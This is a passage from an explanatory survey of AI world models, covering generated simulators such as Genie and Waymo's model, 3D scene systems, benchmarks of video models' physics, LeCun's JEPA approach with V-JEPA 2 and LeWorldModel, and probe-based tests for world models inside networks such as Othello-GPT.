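From the start, Google DeepMind has presented the Genie models as training grounds for agents. When it launched Genie 3, it placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, in several generated worlds and gave it goals. SIMA sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated the results without any information about the goals. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that DeepMind sees a similar use for Genie 4, but points out that two minutes is short for a training run.

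Researchers have also used Genie 4 in work on robots. In a demonstration that Mynavi News describes, Gemini 4 Argon broke a task into steps and passed them as text to Genie 4, which then simulated the humanoid robot Apollo following those steps to play checkers. The demonstration did not test whether particular motor commands would move a real checker.

The Waymo World Model has a more specific job. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, introduced it in February 2026 after adapting Genie 3 to driving. It generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements of distance that Waymo's cars also use. Engineers can control it in three ways:

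- Driving actions determine what the simulated car does, so engineers can replay an incident with the car braking earlier or taking another route.
- Scene layout sets the roads, the signals and the positions of other road users.
- Text changes conditions such as the weather or the time of day.

Waymo's world model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo built the model to test its driving software on events that its fleet has rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

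The rarity of these events is also the main reason the results are hard to rely on. Waymo can compare simulated everyday traffic with a huge number of real recordings, but it has very few recordings of elephants, so the model is hardest to check where it is most useful. A roughly correct elephant is probably enough to test whether the car's software recognises an unfamiliar obstacle and stops, but testing whether the car would skid on ice requires a more accurate simulation of the road surface.

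### 3D scenes as stored objects

World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes a system that builds a 3D world from text, images, video or a rough layout of boxes and walls. Users can edit or enlarge a world, join several worlds, and export the result as Gaussian splats, meshes or video.

A Gaussian splat is a small, fuzzy, semi-transparent blob. The file records its position, size, orientation, colour and opacity, and a scene may contain millions of them. To draw a picture, the graphics software works out which splats lie along the line of sight through each pixel, sorts them from front to back and blends their colours:

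C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the colour of splat i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light from splat i that gets past all the splats in front of it. If a dark splat with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.75 is in front of a solid white wall, the pixel's brightness is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. Because this is simple arithmetic, a web browser can display a finished scene quickly without running the neural network again.

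Splats describe how a scene looks but do not form a solid surface, so a ball dropped onto a floor made of splats would fall through. Physics software needs a mesh, a surface made of triangles, to calculate where objects touch. For this purpose, Marble exports a collider mesh, a rough and usually invisible copy of the scene's shapes. It also offers detailed meshes meant to look as good as the splats.

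The mesh records where the surfaces are, but not what happens when something hits them. *Game Worlds on Tap* notes that World Labs' earlier system leaves physics, the player's character and the rules of the game to other software. A developer still has to specify which objects can move, how heavy they are and how much friction they have. For example, Marble could supply the corridor's walls, but a game engine would supply the rule that an agent walking into a wall stays where it is. In POMDP terms, the scene provides most of the observation function, and other software provides the transition function.

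### What happens when the viewer looks away

A stored scene persists because turning the camera does not alter the file. A user can leave a Marble room, come back and find the same chair in the same place. A model that generates each frame afresh has to produce the chair again from its history, so the chair may change. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a castle that has gained an extra tower by the time the visitor returns. A film-maker trying out a shot might accept such a change, but a game designer could not.

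The stored scene is stable but static, so a candle in it will not burn down unless somebody programs the change. A video model can generate the burning candle, the smoke and a person blowing it out without separate instructions for each. Waymo makes a related argument for generated driving scenes. A splat reconstruction breaks down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the route the real car recorded, because no camera saw what was there. A generative model can fill in the missing parts of the scene with plausible imagery.

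In October 2025, World Labs tried a compromise between video and 3D models with RTFM (Real-Time Frame Model), which stored no explicit geometry. According to Rubloff's *World Labs Announces RealTime Frame Model (RTFM)*, it generated each new frame directly from earlier ones and ran at interactive speed on a single Nvidia H100 processor. It attached a camera position and direction to every stored frame, so when a user turned back towards a doorway, it could base the new view on earlier frames of that doorway, however old they were.

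Atlas, which World Labs announced on 1 September 2026, extends this idea. According to *Atlas* (2026), it is a diffusion transformer that works on text, images, camera positions and depth maps, which record how far away each pixel is. Like a language model, it generates one element at a time, but each image in its context has a position in 3D space. It can generate up to a minute of 1440p video along a chosen camera path. It can also combine its depth maps into a point cloud and convert that into splats.

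A self-described World Labs employee on Hacker News says that many of the Atlas results shown are frames generated without an explicit 3D scene. Users can therefore choose between a stored scene and newly generated views.

Atlas reconstructs what its input photographs show and invents the rest. In one of World Labs' examples, it turns a single photograph of a garden into an aerial view with the correct garden and invented surroundings. Adding a second photograph corrects the cottage next door, and adding a third, of the main house, makes the whole scene accurate. Invented detail is helpful for an artist, but a robot that practices in a reconstructed building could learn to use a door that does not exist.

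World Labs reports that Atlas's average error in the positions of reconstructed points is about 2.5%, or roughly 25 centimetres at a distance of ten metres. The best specialised model it tested had an error of 2.9%. Atlas had the lowest error on six of seven datasets. Human judges compared its camera control with that of five video generators, and 75% to 94% preferred Atlas, depending on the rival. But Atlas received the exact camera path as numbers, while the others received a description in words. Diario TI's *World Labs presenta Atlas, un modelo de IA* points out that World Labs ran all these tests itself.

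World Labs released Frameboy, the real-time version, on 5 November. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) reports up to 15 frames per second on powerful cloud processors and acknowledges that this is expensive compared with ordinary rendering. The company released the full version of Atlas on 12 November. It now offers Atlas with tools for building scenes, changing their lighting and turning splats into meshes, and with an interface for other developers' software.

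Frameboy's user controls only the camera, so the rest of the world does not have to respond to the user's actions. This makes consistency much easier to achieve than in Genie 4, where a user can knock something over. World Labs says that, for robots that handle objects, Atlas "aids in building" a simulation from recordings. The company's taxonomy treats rendering a world and simulating its responses as separate functions.

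### Do video models get physics right?

The claim that video models simulate the physical world became prominent with OpenAI's Sora in 2024. In its report, OpenAI said that abilities nobody had programmed appeared as it trained the model at larger scale. For example, objects often continued to exist while hidden from view, and a painter's brush left lasting strokes on the canvas. OpenAI also acknowledged that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

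Builders of these models argue that if training keeps reducing prediction error over enough varied footage, the model should come to rely on something like physical knowledge. It cannot memorise every falling cup, because each one differs in angle, lighting and height, but an internal representation of how objects fall would reduce the error on all of them. On this view, a scene that stays coherent for minutes while a user interferes with it would be evidence of that knowledge.

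TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* gives the usual objection that a model can produce a convincing ball rolling down a hill without any grasp of the underlying rules. For example, a dropped ball falls about 1.23 metres in half a second, but if gravity in the generated world is 20% too weak, it falls only 0.98 metres. Few viewers would notice the difference, but a robot trained to catch that ball would miss a real one by about 25 centimetres. Even larger errors in mass and friction can go unnoticed, because a video often gives no direct sign of either.

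*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) examines what video models learn, using a simulated world whose laws the researchers wrote. They trained diffusion models on up to three million clips of balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. Each model saw the first few frames, which were enough to work out the balls' speed, and had to generate the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speed in the generated video.

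When the sizes and speeds fell within the training range, the predictions were close to perfect. Outside that range, the error was about ten times as large. More data and bigger models reduced the error inside the range but made little difference outside it.

The mistakes suggested that the models were copying similar examples instead of applying a law. When the training data had a wide gap in speeds, a ball with a speed inside the gap drifted towards a training speed on one side of it. When all the training squares were one colour and all the training balls another, a ball in the squares' colour turned into a square.

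Results were much better for new combinations of familiar objects. A second set of experiments used clips of several kinds of objects interacting, and tested combinations that were missing from the training data. With 6 combinations in the training data, human judges found 67% of the generated test videos physically abnormal. With 60, they found 10% abnormal.

Both sides can cite these results. A model trained on a large share of all online video will meet few objects or speeds that are completely new, and most requests will ask for new combinations, such as an elephant on a city street. But a simulator for robots or cars also has to be accurate for values outside the usual range, such as the weight of an unusually heavy box, and Kang's models failed on such values. The study is from 2024 and used small models and simple shapes, so it doesn't establish how much today's largest systems extrapolate.

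*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests commercial models on real footage. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 scenarios involving solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles, for a total of 396 videos. A model receives the beginning of an event and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos. Two real takes of the same event never match exactly, so a score of 100% means that the generated video differs from a real one no more than two real takes differ from each other.

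The best model in the original study scored 29.5%, and Sora scored 10%. Yet Sora's videos were the hardest for a separate AI model to tell apart from real ones. This is the clearest evidence that a model can produce realistic videos without getting the physics right. Sora was at some disadvantage because it received a single image, which can't show how fast a ball is rolling, while the top scorer received several frames. MAGI-1, a later model, scored 30% when it started from an image and 56% when it started from a clip, according to its developers.

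Scores have continued to rise. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a winning score of 62.6% in a Physics-IQ competition. The team had a video generator produce several candidates and used a second model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, to favour those that developed predictably, without retraining the generator. The generator could evidently produce more realistic physics than it usually did, but its training had not made it do so reliably. V-JEPA 2 predicts representations instead of pixels, the approach LeCun favours.

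Other tests rely on human judgement. In *VideoPhy-2* (2025), Bansal and colleagues asked models for videos of 200 kinds of action, such as throwing a discus, and had people judge whether each video matched the request and obeyed common-sense physics. On the hard prompts, only 22% of the best model's videos met both criteria. Later models may well do better. Google claims that Genie 4 handles collisions and aerodynamics better, but neither of its release posts gives a score on such a benchmark.

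Physics-IQ and VideoPhy-2 also leave out actions, which matter most to an agent. A more direct test is to run the same robot policy in the model and in reality. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), after adapting the video generator Veo to take robot movements as input. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks on a two-armed robot. The model was good at predicting which versions would do better, even when the researchers added unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. Ranking policies is easier than predicting exactly how often each will succeed, since an error that affects all of them equally leaves the order unchanged. But a ranking is often what a developer needs when choosing which policy to try on a real robot.

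## Why do some researchers predict representations instead of pixels?

A video generator has to generate every pixel of each frame, including those that don't affect what a robot or car should do next. Yann LeCun and others argue that this is the wrong training target for an agent's world model. They train networks to predict an abstract representation of what comes next, which the network never has to turn into a picture.

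### LeCun's argument

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) starts from how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system might need thousands of reinforcement learning trials just to learn to slow down for a bend. LeCun thinks this is because the teenager already has a model of how objects move, learned mostly by watching. He wants machines to learn the same way, by predicting what happens in video.

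Much of a video is unpredictable. LeCun's examples are the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond. He argues that no model can predict the exact pixels for long, and that trying to do so uses enormous resources on irrelevant details. He concludes that a model should predict a representation that leaves those details out.

Suppose a white ball rolls across dark ground in front of a bush. The ball covers 100 pixels and the leaves cover 10,000, and each leaf pixel is equally likely to be dark (0) or bright (1). The best guess for a leaf pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 either way. The leaves therefore add 2,500 to the total error, which training cannot remove. Putting the ball in completely the wrong place adds only 200, even though the ball is the one thing worth predicting.

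This example is a little unfair to current video generators, which don't output an average. A diffusion model produces one sharp arrangement of leaves out of the many possible ones, so it can handle unpredictability. But it still has to learn what leaves look like and generate them every time, so that part of LeCun's objection still applies. In his terms, a generative model can move irrelevant details into a random variable, but it cannot eliminate them.

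People outside LeCun's circle see the same drawback. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says a big disadvantage of predicting whole observations is that they may contain "irrelevant or distractor variables". Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, blamed the same problem for the extra fingers that image generators often added to hands.

LeCun also expects abstract representations to let a model predict further ahead. A driver can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds. The path over the next half hour depends on traffic lights and other drivers, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. He therefore proposes stacking several predictors, with the higher ones using coarser representations to predict further ahead.

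### How a JEPA works

LeCun's design for predicting representations is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, it processes two related pieces of data, x and y. For example, x might be a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road, and y a clip of what the car does next.

1. The context encoder turns x into a vector, sₓ.
2. The target encoder turns y into a vector, s_y.
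3. The predictor estimates s_y from sₓ, sometimes with the help of an extra variable, z.
4. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the real s_y:

L = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z))

Ideally, the vectors contain the car's position, direction and speed but nothing about the trees beside the road. The variable z represents the information missing from x, which here is whether the car turns left or right. A predictor that minimised the average squared error without using z would put the car midway between the two branches, where there is no road. If the predictor also receives z, it can predict one turn for z = 0 and the other for z = 1.

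For planning, the predictor also needs the agent's action as an input. The result is a latent dynamics model like the one in Dreamer 3, but it doesn't have to reconstruct its observations, so its encoder can drop anything that is hard to predict.

### Why a JEPA can collapse

This freedom causes the main problem in training a JEPA. The loss rewards vectors that are easy to predict, and the easiest vector to predict is one that never changes. In the five-cell corridor, an encoder could map the view from every cell to the number 7. The predictor would always output 7, and the loss would be exactly zero, even though the vector would hold no information about the agent's location. Researchers call this representation collapse. A model that predicts pixels cannot lower its loss this way because its target is the real next frame, which training cannot alter.

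LeCun describes another way to get the same result. If z can hold as much information as s_y, the predictor can copy z without using x. He therefore sets four goals for training: sₓ should contain as much information as possible about x, s_y should contain as much as possible about y, s_y should be easy to predict from sₓ, and z should contain as little information as possible.

Researchers have tried several ways to meet these goals:

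- **Contrastive training** also uses mismatched pairs, such as the fork in the road followed by a clip of a kitchen, and increases the distance between their vectors. LeCun argues against it because the number of mismatched pairs it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the vectors.
- **VICReg** checks the vectors for a whole batch of examples. It penalises any component that hardly varies, which rules out answering 7 every time. It also penalises components that rise and fall together, so the encoder cannot satisfy the first rule by repeating one number throughout the vector.
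- **A slow-moving target encoder** has weights that are a running average of the context encoder's weights. The loss adjusts the context encoder and the predictor but cannot directly adjust the target encoder to make the answers easier.
- **A frozen encoder**, which researchers have already trained for some other purpose, cannot collapse because its weights no longer change. But the world model is then limited to whatever that encoder happens to represent.

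A newer remedy comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote. They point out that the slow-moving encoder does not in general minimise any well-defined loss, so it is hard to say why it works. The closest earlier system to theirs, PLDM, has a loss with seven terms, and its developers have to balance six of them by hand. LeWorldModel has two:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

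Here z is the latent vector for a frame, ẑ is the prediction and Z is a batch of latent vectors. The first term is the prediction error. The second pushes the vectors in the batch towards a Gaussian distribution, a cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Measuring the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult, so the program picks 1,024 random directions and records where each vector falls along each of them. Each direction gives a list of numbers that a standard statistical test can compare with a bell curve. This method is based on a theorem from 1936, which states that a cloud with the right shape along every direction has the right shape overall. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike along every direction instead of a bell curve, so the penalty would be large.

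In practice, only λ needs tuning. On one test task, Maes and colleagues found that both terms fell smoothly during training, while several of PLDM's terms fluctuated.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of LeCun's idea on a physical robot, using a Meta system trained in two stages.

They first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of online video and a million still images. A program hid parts of each clip, and the predictor had to estimate the representations of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, the system used a slowly updated target encoder. This stage involved no actions, so afterward the model could estimate representations of missing video but could not predict the result of a particular movement.

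The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action was seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The predictor learned to estimate the next frame's representation from the current frame's representation and the action. The training data had no rewards, and no labels for the arm's task or whether it succeeded.

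V-JEPA 2's abstract representation of a frame contains more numbers than the frame. The encoder turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in all, while a frame of 256 × 256 pixels with three colours has fewer than 200,000. Any benefit V-JEPA 2 gets from predicting representations therefore doesn't come from making the data more compact.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then searches for suitable actions:

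1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into representations.
2. A program draws several hundred candidate actions at random from a bell curve.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that would follow from each one.
4. The program keeps the candidates whose predictions are closest to the goal, moves and narrows the bell curve to fit them, and draws again.
5. After several rounds the robot carries out the winning action, takes a new image and starts over.

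Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded behaviour and has no world model, and with Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to accept robot actions. These are the success rates in the laboratory where they tested all three, with ten trials per task:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos | Octo |
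|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% | 10% |

With ten trials, a ten-point difference is a single success, but the gaps on the cup tasks are much too large for that to matter. The comparison with Cosmos is the important one for this dispute, though it is unequal. Cosmos was larger, with seven billion parameters, and had learned from far more data, 20 million hours of video. It also had more time per action, four minutes compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. But generating video is so slow that Cosmos could evaluate only 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2 evaluated 800. Each candidate took Cosmos about 150 times as long.

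The result is strong evidence that searching through representations is much more practical on current hardware. It is weaker evidence that V-JEPA 2 predicts more accurately, since planning with Cosmos might have produced better actions if it had tested as many. Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report trying to control a robot with Cosmos, so other developers may get better results with it.

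For V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way "forward" is. Errors build up over longer rollouts, so the system has not shown the long-range prediction that LeCun expects from abstraction.

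The same encoder did well at recognising and anticipating what people do in videos. On a test that depends on understanding movement, a billion-parameter version got 75.3% right, compared with a published score of 56.1% for VideoMAEv2, a model of the same size that learns by reconstructing missing pixels. The two models were trained on different data and may have used different classifiers, so the prediction target may explain only part of the gap.

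Another test used kitchen videos that stopped one second before the next action, such as washing the sink. The correct action was among V-JEPA 2's five best guesses 39.7% of the time. The best earlier system, built around a language model with eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6%. This supports learning from video, but it doesn't isolate the effect of predicting representations, because the two systems differ in almost everything else.

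### LeWorldModel and the surprise test

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It represents each frame with 192 numbers and learns both its encoder and its predictor from scratch, using reward-free recordings of simulated tasks. It plans much as V-JEPA 2 does, by searching for actions that bring the predicted vector close to the goal's vector.

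Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM and with DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. LeWorldModel did best at moving a two-jointed arm to a target and at pushing a T-shaped block into position, where its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in 3D, but LeWorldModel did better on that task when both systems had the same amount of computation for planning. LeWorldModel uses about 200 times fewer vectors than DINO-WM to represent a scene, so it plans up to 48 times faster.

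It did worse than both rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect that SIGReg, their remedy for collapse, is the cause. The agent's position takes only two numbers to describe, but SIGReg pushes the encoder to spread its outputs evenly over 192 dimensions. The penalty that keeps the encoder from discarding information can therefore also make it represent variety that the task doesn't have.

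They also tested what the model had learned about physics. LeCun predicted in a 2022 paper that such knowledge would emerge in stages. To predict how a scene will look from a slightly different angle, a model needs something like a representation of depth, which also shows which objects are in front of others. The model could then learn that objects still exist while hidden, and later that they fall when nothing supports them.

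Psychologists study this knowledge in infants by showing them impossible events and watching for surprise. A model's equivalent of surprise is the gap between its prediction and what happened. Garrido and colleagues used this method in 2025 on models trained with natural video. Maes and colleagues later altered recordings from three simulated environments so that an object changed colour or jumped to a random place. The jumps raised the prediction error significantly in all three environments. The colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

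A model that keeps physical facts and drops superficial ones should respond this way. But the jumps were large, the model had trained in the same environments, and the test covered only one basic rule, that objects move continuously. It did not test gravity or collisions. The weak response to colour is also an advantage only when colour doesn't matter, whereas a model for driving would need to notice when a traffic light changes.

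These experiments included only JEPAs and policies without a world model, so they cannot show that LeWorldModel is better than a model trained on pixels. A follow-up, *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), appeared three months later.

### The case for reconstruction

Eric Xing and colleagues made the main reply to LeCun in *Critiques of World Models* (2025). They want a model to simulate "actionable possibilities", as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports, rather than copy the world in full. But they think predictions should be checked against something observable. *PAN* (2025), which describes a world model built on these ideas, lists three dangers of training purely in latent space: the representation can collapse, it can lose important information, and the penalties that prevent collapse are brittle.

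The paper also relies on a theorem from Xing and colleagues. According to the paper, a model that reconstructs observations well must also predict well in latent space, but the reverse is not true. Intuitively, if a predicted frame is nearly identical to the real one, an encoder will normally turn both into nearly identical vectors. But very different frames can also produce identical vectors, as they do when the encoder outputs 7 for every cell of the corridor.

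The theorem does not fully answer LeCun's objection, because it applies to a model that already reconstructs well. LeCun argues that no model can do this when the future is unpredictable, and that a model with limited resources will waste them trying. LeWorldModel has since weakened the criticism that predicting representations is brittle, at least for small models in simulation, but the concern about lost information is harder to dismiss.

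*A Definition and Roadmap*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact pixels should not be the ultimate goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to identify what a compressed representation has lost.

LeWorldModel is an example. After training it, Maes and colleagues added a decoder that turned its vectors back into pictures, purely to see what the vectors contained. The pictures showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. That angle can determine whether the robot picks up a cube, so it is not the sort of irrelevant detail that LeCun had in mind. The researchers could easily have missed this loss without the decoder.

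LeCun tends to equate unpredictable details with irrelevant ones in his argument, but the two often differ. For example, it may be impossible to predict whether somebody has slid a small bolt across a door, but the bolt matters a great deal to a robot that has to leave the room. A JEPA might drop the bolt because it is unpredictable, and a pixel model might get it wrong because it covers so few pixels that the error adds little to the training loss. Neither training target contains information about what the robot needs to do.

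LeCun recognises this problem. He writes that what a JEPA leaves out depends implicitly on the design of its networks, and suggests also training it to predict a few quantities known to be useful. His variable z could also help by letting the model predict both possible positions of the bolt. But the predictors in LeWorldModel and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 have no such variable and output a single prediction for each action, so this part of his proposal remains untested in both.

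Models trained on pixels have also produced capable agents, which counts against the view that pixel prediction is a dead end. Maes and colleagues credit several of these models, including Dreamer 4, with helping policies learn from less experience. *Business World Model* (2026) claims that systems that generate game worlds, such as Oasis, are strictly speaking not world models, because they do not explicitly support reasoning and planning. That may be true of Oasis, but Dreamer 4 is harder to exclude because its agent improved by practising in the game world it generates.

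No comparison in *V-JEPA 2* or *LeWorldModel* isolates the choice between pixels and representations. The robot experiment used the same processor for V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos, but not the same training data, model size or number of candidate actions. The equal-computation test in *LeWorldModel* compared two models that both predict representations, one of which benefited from earlier training on 124 million images. A fair test would train two networks of the same size on the same video with the same amount of computation, changing only the prediction target, and have both control the same robot. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also thinks only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters.

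Developers have started to combine the two approaches. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) finds that developers of latent dynamics models, video generators and JEPAs have borrowed from one another's work since 2024. PAN predicts the next latent state and then uses a video generator to turn it into pictures, so that observations still correct the latent predictions. The winning Physics-IQ team reversed this order, making clips with a video generator and then using V-JEPA 2 to choose among them.

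## What counts as a world model inside a trained network?

Anyone who claims to have found a world model inside a language model has to explain what would count as one, and good performance is not enough. A programmer could write a look-up table that gives the correct next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe, but it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this example to explain why their 2025 definition concerns what happens inside a network rather than how accurate its output is.

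### Two routes from the world to a model

One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of this single neuron showed whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted sentiment as well as the best systems of the time. The definition breaks the example into parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sentiment example |
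|---|---|---|
| W | The world | Reviewers and their emotions |
| α | The process that turns the world into data | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | The network's input | The text of a review so far |
| f₁ | The first part of the network's calculation | Everything up to the chosen activations |
| Z | The activations at that point | The values of all the neurons |
| f₂ | The rest of the calculation | Everything after those activations |
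| Y | The output | The next character |
| M | A simplified version of the world | The reviewer's sentiment |
| φ | A simple description of the world | A person's label for the sentiment |
| g | A simple function that reads the activations | The value of one neuron |

Take a customer, w, who is delighted with a new kettle. There are two routes from this customer to M. A person can label the customer's mood directly, which gives φ(w). Alternatively, the customer writes a review, α(w), the network turns the text into activations, f₁(α(w)), and g picks out the value of the sentiment neuron. The network contains a model of reviewers' moods if both routes give the same answer:

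φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Hardly any network gets every case right, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation, though they don't specify how close it must be. A rough approximation may mean that the network combines a world model with other, cruder rules.

Both φ and g have to come from a class of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Without this limit, every network would qualify, because a researcher could perform any calculation on the activations and call the result a model of the world. For φ, it is often enough that a person can understand the description and apply it. For g, the usual choice is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations:

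g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

In the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) explains why the probe has to be so limited. If the probe were a deep network, it might learn to work out the state of the world from the text, and its success would reveal little about the language model.

### Ruling out trivial cases

A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions.

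A world model counts as "learned" only if no comparably simple function can read M directly from the input. Suppose a network receives logs of an agent that starts at the left end of the five-cell corridor and never walks into a wall. The agent's cell is 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. This is a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe could read the cell from the raw log without the network.

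If the agent does walk into walls, the sum no longer tracks its position. An agent in cell 1 that tries to move left, is blocked by the wall, and then moves right ends up in cell 2, but the sum gives 1. If a linear probe can read the correct cell from the activations in such cases, the network has done a calculation that the probe could not do.

The input can contain more information than it seems to. Suppose a system's state takes n numbers to describe and changes smoothly by a fixed rule, and an observer records only one number at each step. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, any 2n + 1 consecutive recordings contain a complete, though possibly distorted, copy of the state.

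The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. Suppose a camera records only the angle, which is 10° in one frame and 12° a tenth of a second later. The difference gives a speed of about 20° per second. A network trained to predict the next angle can therefore compute the speed from two neighbouring inputs, so finding the speed in its activations with a probe doesn't show that the network has discovered a hidden quantity.

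Takens's theorem guarantees only that the information is present, and extracting it may take a complicated function. Researchers therefore need to test linear probes on both the raw recordings and the activations. If a linear probe succeeds only on the activations, the network has put the information into a more accessible form.

That comparison can be unfair when the activations contain far more numbers than the input, because the probe then has more weights to fit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, drawing on a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang, suggest passing the input through a random function, such as an untrained network, and training the same probe on the result. If this works equally well, training the network made no difference. Hewitt and Liang also proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. A probe that does almost as well on these labels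 as on real ones may simply be memorising.

The task can also make a world model unsurprising. If a network is trained to report the agent's cell, its later layers are bound to encode the cell. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the network's output. Sentiment qualifies because one can tell almost nothing about a reviewer's mood from the next character of the review. "Emergent" here does not mean that the model appears suddenly during training.

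A network may also contain information that it never uses. For example, one group of activations might encode the cell while all the later layers take their input from another group. With thousands of activations, a probe can often find some weighted sum that matches a simple fact. A "causal" world model has to affect the output, which researchers test with causal interventions. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1, the reviews became positive.

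A stricter condition, being "causally complete", requires M to determine the output entirely. The sentiment neuron does not meet it, because it affects the tone of the text but does not determine each character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think researchers may find complete models in networks trained on artificial tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face, but probably never in ChatGPT.

Their last condition allows for "local" world models, which explain the network's behaviour only on some inputs. In 2021, for instance, Li, Nye and Andreas used probes to find representations of the situations in simple adventure games, but there was no evidence that the same representations mattered when the language model processed other kinds of text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

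### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to test for all this used the board game Othello. On each turn, a player puts a disc on an 8 × 8 board so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its colour depends on much of the game so far.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the researchers gave it no information about the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a version on data that excluded every game starting with one particular opening move out of the four possible, about a quarter of all games. Its error rate was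 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

Next, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% for an untrained copy of the network. Small nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained copy. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend this kind of comparison as a control, and it shows that the nonlinear probes' accuracy depended on the network's training.

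*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe also works, as long as it is trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
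| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the network only has to represent which discs the current player can trap, whatever their colour.

Simple arithmetic shows why the linear probe for colour failed. Suppose the network stores m = 1 for "mine" and m = −1 for "yours", and t = 1 on black's turn and t = −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe calculates am + bt + c. Its scores for the two black cases, (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Therefore, no choice of weights can make both black cases score higher than both white ones.

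So with linear probes, the same network meets the definition if M labels the discs "mine" and "yours", but not if it labels them black and white. A failed probe is weak evidence that a network has no world model, since the researcher may have been looking for the wrong M.

The 99.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because empty squares are easy to identify. A square is empty exactly when its token has not appeared in the game, so a linear function of the input can detect it. Nanda and colleagues could already tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. Identifying empty squares therefore hardly counts under the "learned" condition, but identifying the colours does, because no simple sum over the moves shows which discs have changed sides.

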